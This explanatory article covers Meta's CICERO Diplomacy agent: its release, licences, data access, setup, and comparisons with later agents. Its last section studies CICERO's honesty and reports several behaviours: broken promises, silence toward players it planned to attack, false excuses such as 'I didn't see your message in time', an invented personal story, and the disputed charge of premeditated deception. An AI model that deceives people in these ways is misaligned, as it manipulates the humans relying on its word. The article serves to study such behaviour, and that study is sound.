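# Meta's release of the CICERO code and models, and how researchers have reused them

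## What Meta released, and on what terms

CICERO is an AI agent that plays the board game Diplomacy and negotiates with other players in written English. Researchers at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab, built it and presented it in November 2022. Meta published the agent's code and trained models at the same time. It did not publish the human games used to train them, and researchers who wanted those had to submit a proposal. In its announcement, *CICERO* (2022), Meta said it hoped others would build on the work responsibly.

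Diplomacy is a game for seven players, each controlling a European power at the start of the twentieth century. The map has 75 regions, including 34 supply centres, which determine how many armies and fleets a player can keep. A player who holds 18 supply centres wins. In the spring and autumn of each game year, players first negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's, and a fleet can carry an army across water. The side with more support usually takes a contested region, and if support is equal, usually nobody moves. A player therefore makes almost no progress without help, and has to ask for it from people who want the same territory and whose promises are not binding. Players call this form of the game full-press, and the variant without messages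 no-press or gunboat.

### How CICERO plays a turn

CICERO consists of several models and programs that work in sequence, and people outside Meta have used some of them without the rest. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole design.

The sequence begins with a policy, which is a model's estimate of how likely a player is to choose each possible set of moves. The team trained this policy by imitation, using human games to teach the model to predict a player's orders from the board, the recent moves and the conversation so far. For example, if England has just promised to leave the Channel, the model gives that retreat a higher probability. Imitation is brittle because the model can pick up accidental links between what people write and what they do, and nothing in the training separates good moves from common ones.

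The planner corrects for this with an algorithm named piKL, which treats the turn as a small game of its own. It assumes that every player seeks a high reward while staying fairly close to human habits. For one player with policy π, the quantity to maximise is

U(π) = u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

Here u(π) is the player's expected reward, τ is the imitation policy, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A large λ keeps the prediction close to what humans usually do, and a small λ lets it move towards the options with the highest expected reward. On each pass, the algorithm weights every option by τ × exp(Q/λ), where Q is the option's expected reward against the other players' current policies, and averages the result with those of earlier passes.

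Those rewards come from a value function, a separate model that estimates a player's future reward from a position and a set of moves. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, with the program playing against itself and adjusting to the results. Even in self-play, they kept the program's moves close to the imitation policy, because an earlier no-press agent trained purely by self-play had done badly among humans, whose conventions it had never learned.

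Because conversations are private, the planner predicts each rival's orders from only the messages that CICERO and that rival have exchanged. It then picks CICERO's orders as the best reply, with λ set to 0.003, low enough that CICERO can depart from human habit more freely than it expects others to. Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which CICERO, playing France, offered England a truce. When England agreed, the planner predicted an 85% chance that England would retreat, and pulled the French fleet back. After a hostile reply, it predicted an attack about 90% of the time and sent the fleet against Edinburgh instead. When England demanded that France also vacate Kiel and Holland, the planner withdrew the fleet but kept the armies where they were.

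CICERO bases each message on an intent, which combines the orders it has chosen for itself with a set of orders for its partner. For the partner, it selects the moves that would help CICERO most from those the partner might plausibly make. The dialogue model, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, then writes a message that fits the intent, the board and the conversation. For example, if the intent is to enter Bulgaria with a neighbour's help, the model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?" Tying messages to moves that CICERO actually plans was also the team's main way of keeping the agent honest.

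CICERO filters the dialogue model's messages before sending them. An ensemble of 16 classifiers looks for nonsense, and caught 83% of it in a test on 362 expert-labelled messages. Another filter discards messages that contradict CICERO's intent, and a third discards those that would lower its expected reward, for instance by revealing an attack to the player it plans to attack. The intent filter caught only 65% of the contradictions in its own test, so some CICERO messages may misstate the plan behind them. CICERO replans after each message it sends or receives, and plays its latest intent when time runs out.

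Between August and October 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an online league against 82 people and averaged 25.8% of the score, more than twice their average of 12.4%.

### The inventory and its licences

The release is in a public GitHub repository. Its README, *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, covers both CICERO and Diplodocus, Meta's no-press player. Diplodocus shares much of CICERO's planning code but has no language model, so someone interested only in tactics can use it without the dialogue code.

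| Item | Contents | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Main code | Planning, dialogue and training code for CICERO and Diplodocus | MIT |
| Subfolder "fairdiplomacy_external" | Tools for displaying games and for connecting agents to the site webDiplomacy.net | A version of the AGPL |
| Model weights | The learned numbers that make the trained models work, as a separate download | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| Game logs | CICERO's own games, with the conversations of consenting players | MIT, by the README's wording |

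The MIT licence is among the most permissive software licences. Anyone may use, change, republish and sell the code, provided that copies keep the copyright notice, and Meta gives no warranty. For example, a university lab can extract the planner, rewrite it and post the result, and a company can build the planner into a product without publishing its changes.

The AGPL (Affero General Public License) also allows commercial use, but anyone who distributes the software must supply the source code under the same licence, and anyone who modifies it and lets others use it over a network must offer those users the modified source. A lab can therefore adapt the game viewer for its own desktop computers without sharing the code, but a company that runs an adapted viewer as a website must offer the code to its visitors. Such a company would be wise to keep the viewer's subfolder well apart from anything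 confidential.

CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence, lets people copy, share and adapt the weights if they give credit and do not act primarily for commercial advantage or payment. This restriction depends on how the weights are used and applies to companies and universities alike. A university lab can fine-tune the dialogue model for a paper and share the new weights on non-commercial terms, but cannot sell them. A company cannot put CICERO in a paid game app. It is less clear whether a company can run CICERO for a published safety evaluation, and a company planning to do so would probably want a lawyer's view first.

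The MIT licence on the code is less useful to a company than it first appears. Without the weights, the planner has no starting policy and no value function, and training replacements from scratch requires human games that the repository does not include. Training Meta's weights further may not remove their non-commercial condition, since the result would be an adaptation of them.

The game logs are also incomplete. webDiplomacy tells its users in general terms that the site takes part in AI research, but the league players did not know that a particular game included an AI. Bakhtin and colleagues informed them afterwards and asked for consent to publish their exchanges, and the repository includes only the conversations of those who agreed. CICERO sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, or nearly 11,700 over the 40 games, and the public logs contain only some of these. The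 missing conversations may not be a random sample, since players whom CICERO had betrayed might have been less willing to consent, so a count of broken promises in these logs may be too low.

Apart from the repository, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues deposited a 52.7-megabyte archive on Zenodo, a research archive, with the numbers behind the figures and tables in *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy*. It is useful for checking the published charts but not for running the agent.

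### Getting the weights

Meta's own pages seem inconsistent about whether the models are open. On its gameplay page, Meta AI invites readers to "request access to the model", but on its project page, *AI at Meta presents Cicero*, it sends them to GitHub to download the code and models. The pages differ because anyone could download the model files, but Meta had encrypted them. Under the README's instructions in the first weeks after release, users had to email the team for the password. In *Requesting Key for Cicero?*, a webDiplomacy forum thread, a user who had joined the site on 3 December 2022 reported requesting the key by hand. A few days later, the CICERO team, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, described the model files as open-sourced and said Meta had no plans to host the agent for the public.

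A later version of the README contains the password in plain text, so users don't need to request it. That version survives in a copy of the repository that an outside group, ALLAN-DIP, put on GitHub with its own installation instructions. Because the group edited the file, the copy does not show whether Meta or ALLAN-DIP first published the password, or when. The non-commercial licence still applies.

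Anyone who wants to enter CICERO in games on webDiplomacy.net must get a separate key from the site's operators. A contributor to the forum thread suggested emailing the moderators, and warned that they might expect more of a plan than playing around. Meta's team pointed out on Reddit that people can instead run a private copy of webDiplomacy, which is also open source.

Nobody appears to maintain the original repository any longer, though the evidence is second-hand. *Diplomacy Cicero* (2025), a SourceForge listing for a mirror of the code, describes Meta's project as archived and read-only. ALLAN-DIP's copy was archived too, on 19 March 2026. The files remain usable, but new users should expect to fix any incompatibility with current software themselves.

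### The games Meta kept back

Meta licensed its training data from webDiplomacy. The dataset holds 125,261 games, of which 40,408 include dialogue. The games with dialogue contain 12,901,662 messages, or about 319 per game. Bakhtin and colleagues set aside 20,563 messages for validation and trained the dialogue model on the rest.

Before giving Meta the data, webDiplomacy removed the players' identities and ran software to redact personal information. To check the software, people redacted 100 games by hand, and it caught everything they had found. But with 40,000 games in total, it could still have missed rare cases. The researchers worried because players chat about their lives as well as the game, and attackers can sometimes extract training text from a language model. The second concern applies to the dialogue model that Meta did release, since it was trained on these messages, and redaction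 is the main protection there. Of the pronouns the team searched for in the data, 75% were masculine and 1% feminine. This skew carried over into CICERO's writing, which overused "he" and "him" when referring to other players.

In the paper's supplement, the team stated that only the authors could use the messages, solely for this research, and that there would be no public release. Meta AI nevertheless offered outsiders access by application through its *Request for proposals* (2022), which opened on 15 November 2022 and closed on 24 February 2023, with decisions expected around 10 March. Successful applicants would get the games with dialogue, described as over 40,000 games and nearly 13 million messages. The listed topics included negotiation, reinforcement learning, theory of mind (the ability to reason about what others think), and AI safety and alignment. Meta AI presented Diplomacy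 as a safe setting for studying how to make language models follow particular intentions and how to decide what those intentions should be.

The paperwork was light. Applicants needed a one- or two-page summary in English with the area of interest, relevant earlier work and a timeline for a year's research, plus a CV for every participant and the organisation's tax and contact details. The eligibility rules narrowed the field much more:

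- Only accredited academic institutions and non-governmental organisations with a status equivalent to a US charity could apply, which shut out companies and independent researchers.
- Meta would not consider people who lived in a country under comprehensive US trade sanctions, or who belonged to an academic institution there.
- Government officials, political figures and politically affiliated businesses could not apply, although staff of public universities could.
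- Each applicant could submit one proposal and had to be the principal investigator, the person who leads the project.

The call's only sentence on ethics review required any data a research team collected to satisfy Meta's policies and the institution's review board, the committee that vets research on people. This appears to cover new data, such as games a lab might stage with volunteers, and the call does not require separate approval for reading the webDiplomacy messages. Winners would have had to accept further terms after selection, but the call does not list them, so the conditions attached to the data are not public.

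Neither Meta's call for Diplomacy proposals nor its index of such calls, Meta AI's *Request for Proposals*, lists any recipients. In May 2026, more than three years after the deadline, the index still had the call under "Open Proposals", which looks more like neglect than a sign that Meta was still accepting proposals.

Without the data, researchers cannot repeat the supervised training, the stage in which the models learned from human examples. The training scripts are in the repository, but *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus* describes them as documentation for posterity, since the data they need is missing. For example, the team labelled each human message with an intent, using a separate model trained only on exchanges that looked truthful. Outsiders cannot test how much this choice affected CICERO's honesty, because they would need the data to train the labelling model on deceptive exchanges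 as well, relabel the messages and retrain the dialogue model. They also cannot check whether CICERO composed a striking sentence itself or repeated a line that a human player wrote in 2015.

The reinforcement learning stage can be rerun without human games. It starts from the released models, and the program generates its own games by playing itself. The imitation policy that keeps its play human-like stays fixed, so it doesn't need retraining on human games. A group with enough computing power can therefore retrain the value function, or change the reward and see how the program plays.

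At least two groups have since worked with webDiplomacy's messages. In *Should I Trust You?* (2025), Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, a team led from the University of Maryland, tested a lie detector on what they call Meta's dataset of 40,000 games, and they cite the request for proposals as its origin. They say the messages came from humans and CICERO players, whereas Meta says they came only from humans, but the size matches and it is almost certainly the same data.

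For *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), Li, Ng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University licensed 4,000 games directly from webDiplomacy's administrator instead of going through Meta. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the work, and Daniel Fried, one of the paper's four authors, had also worked on CICERO. The game records include the board, orders and messages for every phase, which is enough for the kind of supervised training that the public release rules out. The group fine-tuned three language models on 18,420 dialogue turns from phases in which a player had gained ground, and the models' negotiating style moved closer to that of the human players.

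The 4,000 games are a selective sample of the site's games. The administrator first identified experienced players with decent ratings, a record of reliability and more than one win, then kept games that included more than three of them and in which nobody had failed to submit moves. Li and colleagues found that players who discussed concrete moves tended to gain more supply centres (a correlation of 0.24), but this correlation may be weaker among beginners. Still, an academic who wants human Diplomacy dialogue today would probably do better to write to the administrator than to Meta.

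## Running CICERO and comparing other agents with it

Researchers outside Meta have run CICERO in their own experiments, so the release works. But it needs a data-centre graphics card and software that was already old in 2022.

### From download to first match

Meta's original instructions are for a Linux machine with Python 3.7, PyTorch 1.7.1 (the library that runs the neural networks) and CUDA 11.0 (Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards). The user installs these, compiles the C++ parts and runs some quick tests. The exact versions matter. For example, Meta's patch to the protobuf library may fail with any version except 3.19.1.

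CICERO is easier to set up from ALLAN-DIP's copy of the repository. The group packaged it as a container image, which bundles a program with the library versions it needs, and one command builds the image. The group wrote its launch script for Jetstream2, a US cloud service for academic research, and the script loads the model files from a fixed path there. Anyone working elsewhere has to change that path.

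According to *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, the user fetches the weights by running a script that takes the password and puts the decrypted files in a `models` folder.

Users next choose an agent. Most tasks start from `run.py`, which reads a configuration file with the task and its settings. The repository has ready-made configurations for CICERO, Diplodocus and several benchmark agents, so users can set up a match without writing code. CICERO's configuration file has a long internal name in Meta's early instructions but is called `cicero` in ALLAN-DIP's copy, so a command written for one may fail in the other.

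In the README's example match, one CICERO agent plays Turkey against six agents that also negotiate but choose their moves by imitation alone, without CICERO's planner. The match therefore shows roughly how much planning adds. Seven equally strong players would each average one seventh of the score, or 14.3%, so a higher average for CICERO means it is outplaying the other agents.

A single match-up like this is not enough, because the seven powers are not equally strong. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, report that CICERO tends to do better as Germany or Italy and worse as Austria, England or Turkey. Testing it only as Turkey would probably understate its strength. Researchers can correct for this by changing the `power_one` setting and playing the same number of games as each power. The reverse match, with one imitation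 agent against six CICEROs, is also useful because six identical opponents share habits that may happen to suit the lone agent.

Luck matters too. For an agent that wins a proportion p of n games, the standard error of its win rate (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At one win in seven, that is about 3.5 percentage points after 100 games and 1.1 points after 1,000.

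People who can't fit two agents in memory can load one and have it play all seven powers. Because every player is then a copy of CICERO, these games can't show whether it is stronger than other agents, and they are more useful for studying how the copies negotiate with one another. The setting is `use_shared_agent`, as in the README's example command, but the README's explanation misspells it as `use_shard_agent`.

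ALLAN-DIP's copy has two further modes. As a player, CICERO joins a game on a server and takes one power. As an adviser, it watches the game and can send the human players proposed messages, proposed moves, predictions of their opponents' moves, or a mixture of these. In the group's example, Austria gets all three and England gets only proposed moves and predictions.

### What hardware it takes

Gu and colleagues built PHOLUS, an adviser based on CICERO, and found that it needed more than 35 GB of graphics memory. They ran it on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre card. Most consumer cards have less than 35 GB, so a typical user will have to rent a machine or apply for time on a university cluster. A match between two different agents may need more memory.

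Retraining CICERO is far more demanding than running it. The README's commands for repeating the reinforcement learning request 256 GPUs on a cluster whose machines share a fast file system. The same code can run on one machine with eight or more GPUs, but according to the README this may be very slow. Most groups can therefore run CICERO or work with its parts, but can't retrain it.

### DipLLM

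The most detailed outside comparison with CICERO is in no-press Diplomacy. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported in *DipLLM* that a fine-tuned language model beat CICERO using a small fraction of CICERO's training data.

They started from Llama 3 8B, an open-weight Meta model with 8 billion parameters. A player can have up to 34 units with about 26 possible orders each, which makes far too many combinations for a language model to consider at once. DipLLM therefore chooses one unit's order at a time. If s is the board and a₁ to a_D are the orders for D units, the probability of the full set is

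π(a₁, …, a_D | s) = π(a₁ | s) × π(a₂ | s, a₁) × … × π(a_D | s, a₁, …, a_(D−1))

In one example, the model is playing Turkey and has already ordered three units to help its fleet in the Ionian Sea move into Greece. The next prompt describes the board in words, lists those three orders and offers six candidate orders for the fleet, including the move to Greece. Because the prompt includes the earlier orders, the model can choose an order for the fleet that fits them.

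To generate training data, the team had an older agent called DipNet, which had learned by imitating human players, play games. At each turn they ran a version of piKL, the algorithm behind CICERO's planner, with DipNet as the model of human habits. This gave each set of orders a value that combined its expected reward with how human it looked. They then fine-tuned Llama to predict the orders, maximising the average of

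log π(a_d | s, a₁, …, a_(d−1)) × exp(Q_d)

where Q_d is the value attached to the order for unit d. The exponential makes the model learn more from high-value orders than from poor ones.

The method needed both fine-tuning and choosing orders one by one. Against six DipNets, the model scored 29.4% with both, 9.9% when it chose orders one by one without fine-tuning, and 0.8% when the team fine-tuned it to choose all its orders at once.

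These figures are sum-of-squares scores, which Meta also used for CICERO. If player i ends with C_i supply centres, the score is

C_i² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²)

If a game ends in a draw with three survivors on 16, 10 and 8 centres, the squares are 256, 100 and 64. These add up to 420, so the players score 61%, 24% and 15%. The leader's 61% score is higher than their 47% share of the centres because squaring rewards a player for pulling ahead, while still giving some credit for a draw.

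For the main test, Xu and colleagues drew agents from a pool of five and played them one against six. The pool consisted of DipLLM, CICERO, DipNet and two agents trained by reinforcement learning: DORA, which started from scratch, and DNVI, which started from human games.

| Agent | Sum-of-squares score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 23.0% ± 0.1 | 22.3% ± 0.2 |
| CICERO | 20.8% ± 0.3 | 20.5% ± 0.2 |
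| DNVI | 6.6% ± 0.1 | 4.3% ± 0.1 |
| DORA | 5.7% ± 0.1 | 4.7% ± 0.1 |
| DipNet | 1.8% ± 0.1 | 1.1% ± 0.1 |

DipLLM led CICERO by 2.2 points on score and 1.8 points on win rate. If the standard errors are right, these leads are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the errors are surprisingly small. A standard error of 0.2 points on a 22.3% win rate would require about 43,000 independent games, and in describing its method the team says only that the games were "numerous".

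A bigger problem is that the comparison used little of CICERO. Players could not send messages, so the dialogue model and message filters were unused. To save time, the team also switched off search for every agent, which removed CICERO's planner and presumably left the policy network to choose moves by itself. Xu and colleagues list CICERO at 2.7 billion parameters, but that is the size of the unused dialogue model.

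The scores also depend on which agents were in the pool. Three of the five were weak, and both leaders must have gained much of their score against them. DipLLM could lead by two points because it is better at exploiting weak players, even if it would not beat CICERO head to head.

Xu and colleagues tested that directly, with one DipLLM against six CICEROs with search switched on. DipLLM played without search, and they repeated the match with CICERO searching to several depths. They report that DipLLM's win rate stayed above 14.3% throughout and that it needed only 10–20% of CICERO's time per turn. This is much better evidence than the pool results, because here CICERO used its planner.

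The paper's appendix makes this result less clear. It reports another set of one-against-six games in which DipLLM, again without search, won only 13.1%. The text names the opponent as DipNet, but the caption says CICERO. CICERO seems more likely, because DipLLM won 25.2% of its games against six DipNets elsewhere in the paper. If so, the 13.1% is hard to reconcile with the claim that DipLLM always won more than one game in seven. But DipLLM was not necessarily the weaker agent. Some games end in draws, so seven equal players would each win less than 14.3% of the time, and DipLLM's average score in these games was 16.7%. With a little search, its score rose to 20.2%. DipLLM is probably somewhat stronger than CICERO at no-press Diplomacy, but the paper has no evidence about negotiation.

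Xu and colleagues say DipLLM used 1.5% of the data that CICERO required, but they estimated CICERO's figure from its GPU use because Meta had not published one. The comparison also seems to leave out the text on which Meta trained Llama and the human games from which DipNet learned. DipLLM still appears to need less data for fine-tuning, since it beat DipNet by 6.7 points after training on the same 500 games.

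### Richelieu, an earlier challenger

An earlier comparison did include negotiation. In *Richelieu*, Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024) built an agent around GPT-4 that guesses the other players' intentions, sets intermediate goals and then negotiates. It improves by playing against itself and storing the results in a memory, where it can look up similar situations later.

The team first entered Richelieu in a no-press pool with CICERO and five older agents, where it scored about 10% more than CICERO. They then ran full-press games between Richelieu and CICERO, in which one agent controlled four countries and the other controlled three, with each copy playing independently. With four countries, Richelieu won 6.8% of the time per country, against 6.0% for CICERO. With three, it won 6.7% against 6.1%.

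Guan and colleagues give no error bars for these figures, but say that they typically played 1,000 rounds. If they played that many in each arrangement, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.6 points, so the lead in wins could easily be luck. Counting draws in which the agent held the most centres increases the lead to about two points. The standard error would then be about 0.9 points, so this larger lead is less likely to be luck.

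Their scores use a tournament system called C-Diplo, so they are not comparable with DipLLM's. C-Diplo gives the leader of a draw 37 points, the next two players 14 and 7, and every player one point per centre plus one for taking part. In the example above, the player with 16 centres would get 54 of the 99 points, or 55%, instead of 61%.

Richelieu is now mainly of historical interest because today's general models are far more capable than GPT-4. Without Richelieu's added modules, GPT-4 won only 0.4% of its games against CICERO.

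### Newer work has other opponents

Developers can now test such models without building an agent like Richelieu around them. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) published a test harness, a program that describes the board to any language model, passes on its messages and submits its orders. The harness lets general models play full-press games without special training. The paper mentions CICERO as earlier work but doesn't use it as an opponent.

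In the harness's standard test, the model always plays France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. It plays 20 games, each ending by 1925, with three rounds of negotiation per phase. Its score adds up the years it survived, its supply centres and a bonus for winning early. Keeping France and the opponents fixed makes the results less noisy, but Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that the results apply only to that position. The scores also don't measure how a model would do against CICERO. Connecting CICERO to the harness looks feasible, since ALLAN-DIP's script already lets it join games on an outside server, but somebody would have to write the link.

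Research in 2026 seems to have moved further from CICERO. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used the same harness to train Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, in full-press games. They cite CICERO but focus on how the model's behaviour changed during training. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) introduces COS-PLAY, an agent that builds a stock of reusable skills, and compares it with GPT-5.4. Playing Austria, both reached seven supply centres in their best games, but GPT-5.4 typically finished with four. Researchers increasingly compare new agents with current general models, which are easier to run than CICERO and more familiar to readers.

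### Checking a claim to beat CICERO

Anyone who reads that an agent has beaten CICERO should look for a few details before relying on it:

- Could the players talk? CICERO's league results left it unclear whether it owed its success to language or strategy, as *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) notes, so a no-press win may say little about the full game. Switching off messages can also change a comparison. In Duffy and colleagues' harness, OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation, but by only 0.65 with it, a gap that could easily be chance.
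- How much did CICERO search? With the planner off, the opponent is only part of CICERO. A good comparison gives the search depth and the time per turn for both agents.
- Who else was playing, and as which powers? A lead in a mixed pool may come from beating the weakest members. Direct matches in both directions, with each agent playing all seven powers equally often, are more convincing.
- How many games were there, and how large are the errors? If two agents each win about one game in seven, a gap of two points only stands clear of chance after roughly 2,500 games for each.

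## Testing whether CICERO is honest

Meta's researchers wrote that CICERO was "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Within a year, outside researchers had read some of its games and called it an expert liar. Much of the disagreement comes from Meta's definition of honesty, under which a message should match the moves CICERO planned when it sent the message.

### How Meta tied messages to moves

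Bakhtin and colleagues trained the dialogue model to fit its messages to an intent, meaning the planned orders for CICERO and its partner. For this they needed an intent for every message in their human games. The orders players finally entered would have been a poor guide, because people lie and change their minds. A model trained on those orders would have learned to associate planned attacks with friendly messages.

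The team therefore trained another model to infer the orders that each message implied. They first removed turns that looked deceptive by estimating how likely a player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", then dropping the 5% of turns with the highest scores. To label a message, they cut the conversation off at that point and added a line from each player confirming the orders, so that the model would predict what the two would do if they had just agreed. On a small hand-labelled test set, the labels matched the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

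During play, the planner supplies the orders CICERO intends to play at that moment. Experts read unfiltered messages from 126 positions and judged 93% of the messages consistent with the plan. The intent filter is meant to catch the rest. It estimates how likely CICERO's planned orders look before and after a message, and discards the message if it makes them look noticeably less likely. Its 65% success rate is a rough figure because the test contained only 20 contradictions.

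A separate value filter stops CICERO from revealing too much. When eight candidate messages differ enough in their likely effect on the game, the filter drops the three that would serve CICERO worst. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who intends to play rock should not announce it. The team thus wanted CICERO to avoid false statements about its plans and to withhold plans that would fail if others knew them. Meta gave one video on its gameplay page the heading "Using honesty as a tactic".

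### How CICERO can still mislead

CICERO can make a promise in good faith and break it minutes later, because it replans after every message and plays its latest plan. Suppose CICERO, playing France, tells England it will stay out of the Channel. Germany then offers to support an attack there, and CICERO's new plan sends in the French fleet. Nothing in the program makes CICERO warn England, and the value filter tends to remove such warnings.

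CICERO's promises about later turns are even less tied to its plans, because the planner chooses orders only for the current turn. For later turns, the intent contains an imitation model's prediction of what a human would do, so CICERO can promise support next spring without having planned any.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026), a collection of stories about AI systems that surprised their developers, includes an account from Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who worked on CICERO. According to Zijlstra, once CICERO had decided to attack a player, or to do something else the player would resent, it stopped writing to them. The dialogue model produced candidate messages that were honest about the plan, and the value filter rejected them all. CICERO sometimes also stopped writing to an ally who turned down its proposal and suggested something less useful to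 CICERO.

If CICERO's plans still involved working with the player, it would often open the next round of talks with "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time" and say it would otherwise have ordered something else. Zijlstra presumes that it learned this from human players, who often say such things after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well unless CICERO used it more than once on the same person. Players often forgave the move as an understandable mistake and kept cooperating, although CICERO was now in a much better position.

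The excuse must usually have been false, since CICERO replans whenever a message arrives. The intent filter was unlikely to catch it, because it compares messages with the orders CICERO is about to play, and the excuse was about the previous turn.

Zijlstra gives no counts, and his account doesn't quite fit the published design, in which the value filter drops only three of eight candidate messages. Other filters presumably removed the rest. Some silences also occurred because a separate model, which had no access to CICERO's plans, determined when to write to each player. Dharna and colleagues present the behaviour as learned through reinforcement learning, which seems wrong. By Zijlstra's account, the silence came from a filter and the excuse probably came from imitating people.

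### The charge of premeditated deception

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) made the more serious charge that CICERO engaged in "premeditated deception", meaning that it made a commitment it never intended to keep. A journal version repeated the charge in May 2024.

Park and colleagues' main example is game 438141, in which CICERO played France. CICERO asked Germany which of them should move into the North Sea, and the two agreed on an invasion. CICERO then promised to back England against any attack there. Once England trusted it, CICERO told Germany that England was counting on French support and that Germany should move in. CICERO finished first, with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Park and colleagues say CICERO can't have changed its mind about supporting England, because it made the promise only after planning the attack with Germany.

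They used the logs that Meta released. They cite the game's file in Meta's archive, and they wrote in *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, an article in The Conversation, that they had examined Meta's own game data. Humans played both England and Germany.

But the file shows only CICERO's conversations with England, Germany and Russia. As *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus* explains, Meta released conversations only with players who consented, so the talks with Austria, Italy and Turkey are missing. CICERO replanned after every message, whoever sent it. A message from Italy, for example, could have changed its plans for the North Sea between its talks with Germany and with England, and outside readers would not know.

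Mike Lewis of Meta's CICERO team addressed this kind of charge in a 2022 tweet, before it was made. He wrote that the agent was designed never to backstab intentionally and that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take", but that it sometimes changed its plans. Park and colleagues treat the statement about backstabbing as a claim that CICERO would never attack its allies, which is more than Lewis said.

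*We need to talk about Cicero*, a LessWrong post, applies Lewis's defence to the North Sea messages and rejects it as an absurd way to think about deception. Under that defence, CICERO could have changed its plan between messages, and even its remark to Germany about England's trust could refer to a plan it had since dropped. The post argues that someone who changes plans every few seconds hardly has intentions at all, and that a person who honestly changes their mind usually tells whoever is relying on them. On this view, what counts is that CICERO's words and moves together misled and harmed another player.

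That is a good argument for calling the episode deceptive, but not for calling it premeditated. Premeditation would mean that CICERO already planned to break the promise when it made it. The planner only chooses moves, and it recalculates them after each message. The promise to England may have contradicted the plan from the start and the filter missed it, or it may have matched a plan that CICERO later abandoned. The dialogue model could have written the scheming-sounding remark to Germany without the planner having plotted anything, because it receives CICERO's conversations with every player and learned from humans who betray one another. Settling the question would require a record of CICERO's intent at each message, which Park and colleagues do not provide.

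They also didn't need the word "intended", because they define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others for some purpose other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or goals of its own. A pattern of broken promises could meet that definition, but the phrase "never intended to keep" adds a claim about intentions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving*, Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds found the case convincing on the definition given. Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh objected that backstabbing is common among human Diplomacy players and that AI systems have no concept of deceiving. He added that people who play against an AI should know it can deceive them. Meta had not told the league players that they were playing against an AI.

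Park and colleagues also give an example that a change of plan can't explain. After a ten-minute outage, a human player asked CICERO where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, one of CICERO's developers, posted the exchange herself. The reply was false, though probably not calculated. The dialogue model tended to invent personal details because human players chat about their lives, and the team had blocked roughly 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone", to limit this. Lewis's assurance covers what CICERO writes about its moves, so it doesn't apply to a message like this one.

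### Counting broken promises

Striking examples from a few games can't show how often CICERO deceives people. Jonathan May of the University of Southern California called this "an important and difficult question" in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (USC Viterbi School of Engineering, 2024). A team led from the University of Maryland, which included May, tried to answer it in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*.

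The team ran 24 games, with humans in 69 seats and copies of CICERO in the other 99. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours, and told them that a bot was present but not which powers it controlled. Before each round of negotiation, the players entered the moves they were planning. They also labelled every message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and every message they received as true or a lie. Humans and CICERO sent 27,665 messages in total.

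To compare words with moves, the team used Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a structured notation for what a sentence says. They annotated 8,878 utterances by hand and used them to train and test a program that extracts moves from messages. This gave them two measures. If a is a move that a player promises or agrees to make, and F is the set of orders the player finally enters, then

broken commitment = 1 if a ∉ F, and 0 otherwise

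If a is instead a move that somebody suggests to the player, and P is the set of orders the player had planned before negotiating, then

persuasion = 1 if a ∈ F and a ∉ P, and 0 otherwise

Suppose Germany plans to enter the North Sea, and England suggests Sweden instead. If Germany moves to Sweden, England has persuaded it. If Germany agrees but attacks Norway, it has broken a commitment. It has also broken a commitment if it agrees, then moves to Denmark to hold off France and doesn't tell England. The measure therefore counts changes of plan as well as lies, and avoids the argument about what CICERO intended.

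CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally strong. The results for each power are more informative. Playing Austria, CICERO finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres and humans with 1.0. Playing Italy, they averaged 4.1 and 3.9 respectively.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
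|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 (0.58%) | 7.0% |
| Human to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |

Per message, CICERO broke commitments to humans about half as often as humans broke them to each other. But the detector behind these counts was often wrong. In a comparison with expert judgements on 4,792 messages, it flagged 39, of which the experts confirmed 20 (a precision of 0.51), and missed 8 of the 28 cases the experts found (a recall of 0.71). If about half the flags in each group were wrong, only some 27 broken commitments by CICERO and 18 by humans would remain, few enough that a handful of games could account for the gap. The errors may also be unevenly spread between the groups. The detector sometimes invented a move when a player just replied "Sure", which would inflate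 the count for whichever group wrote more such replies.

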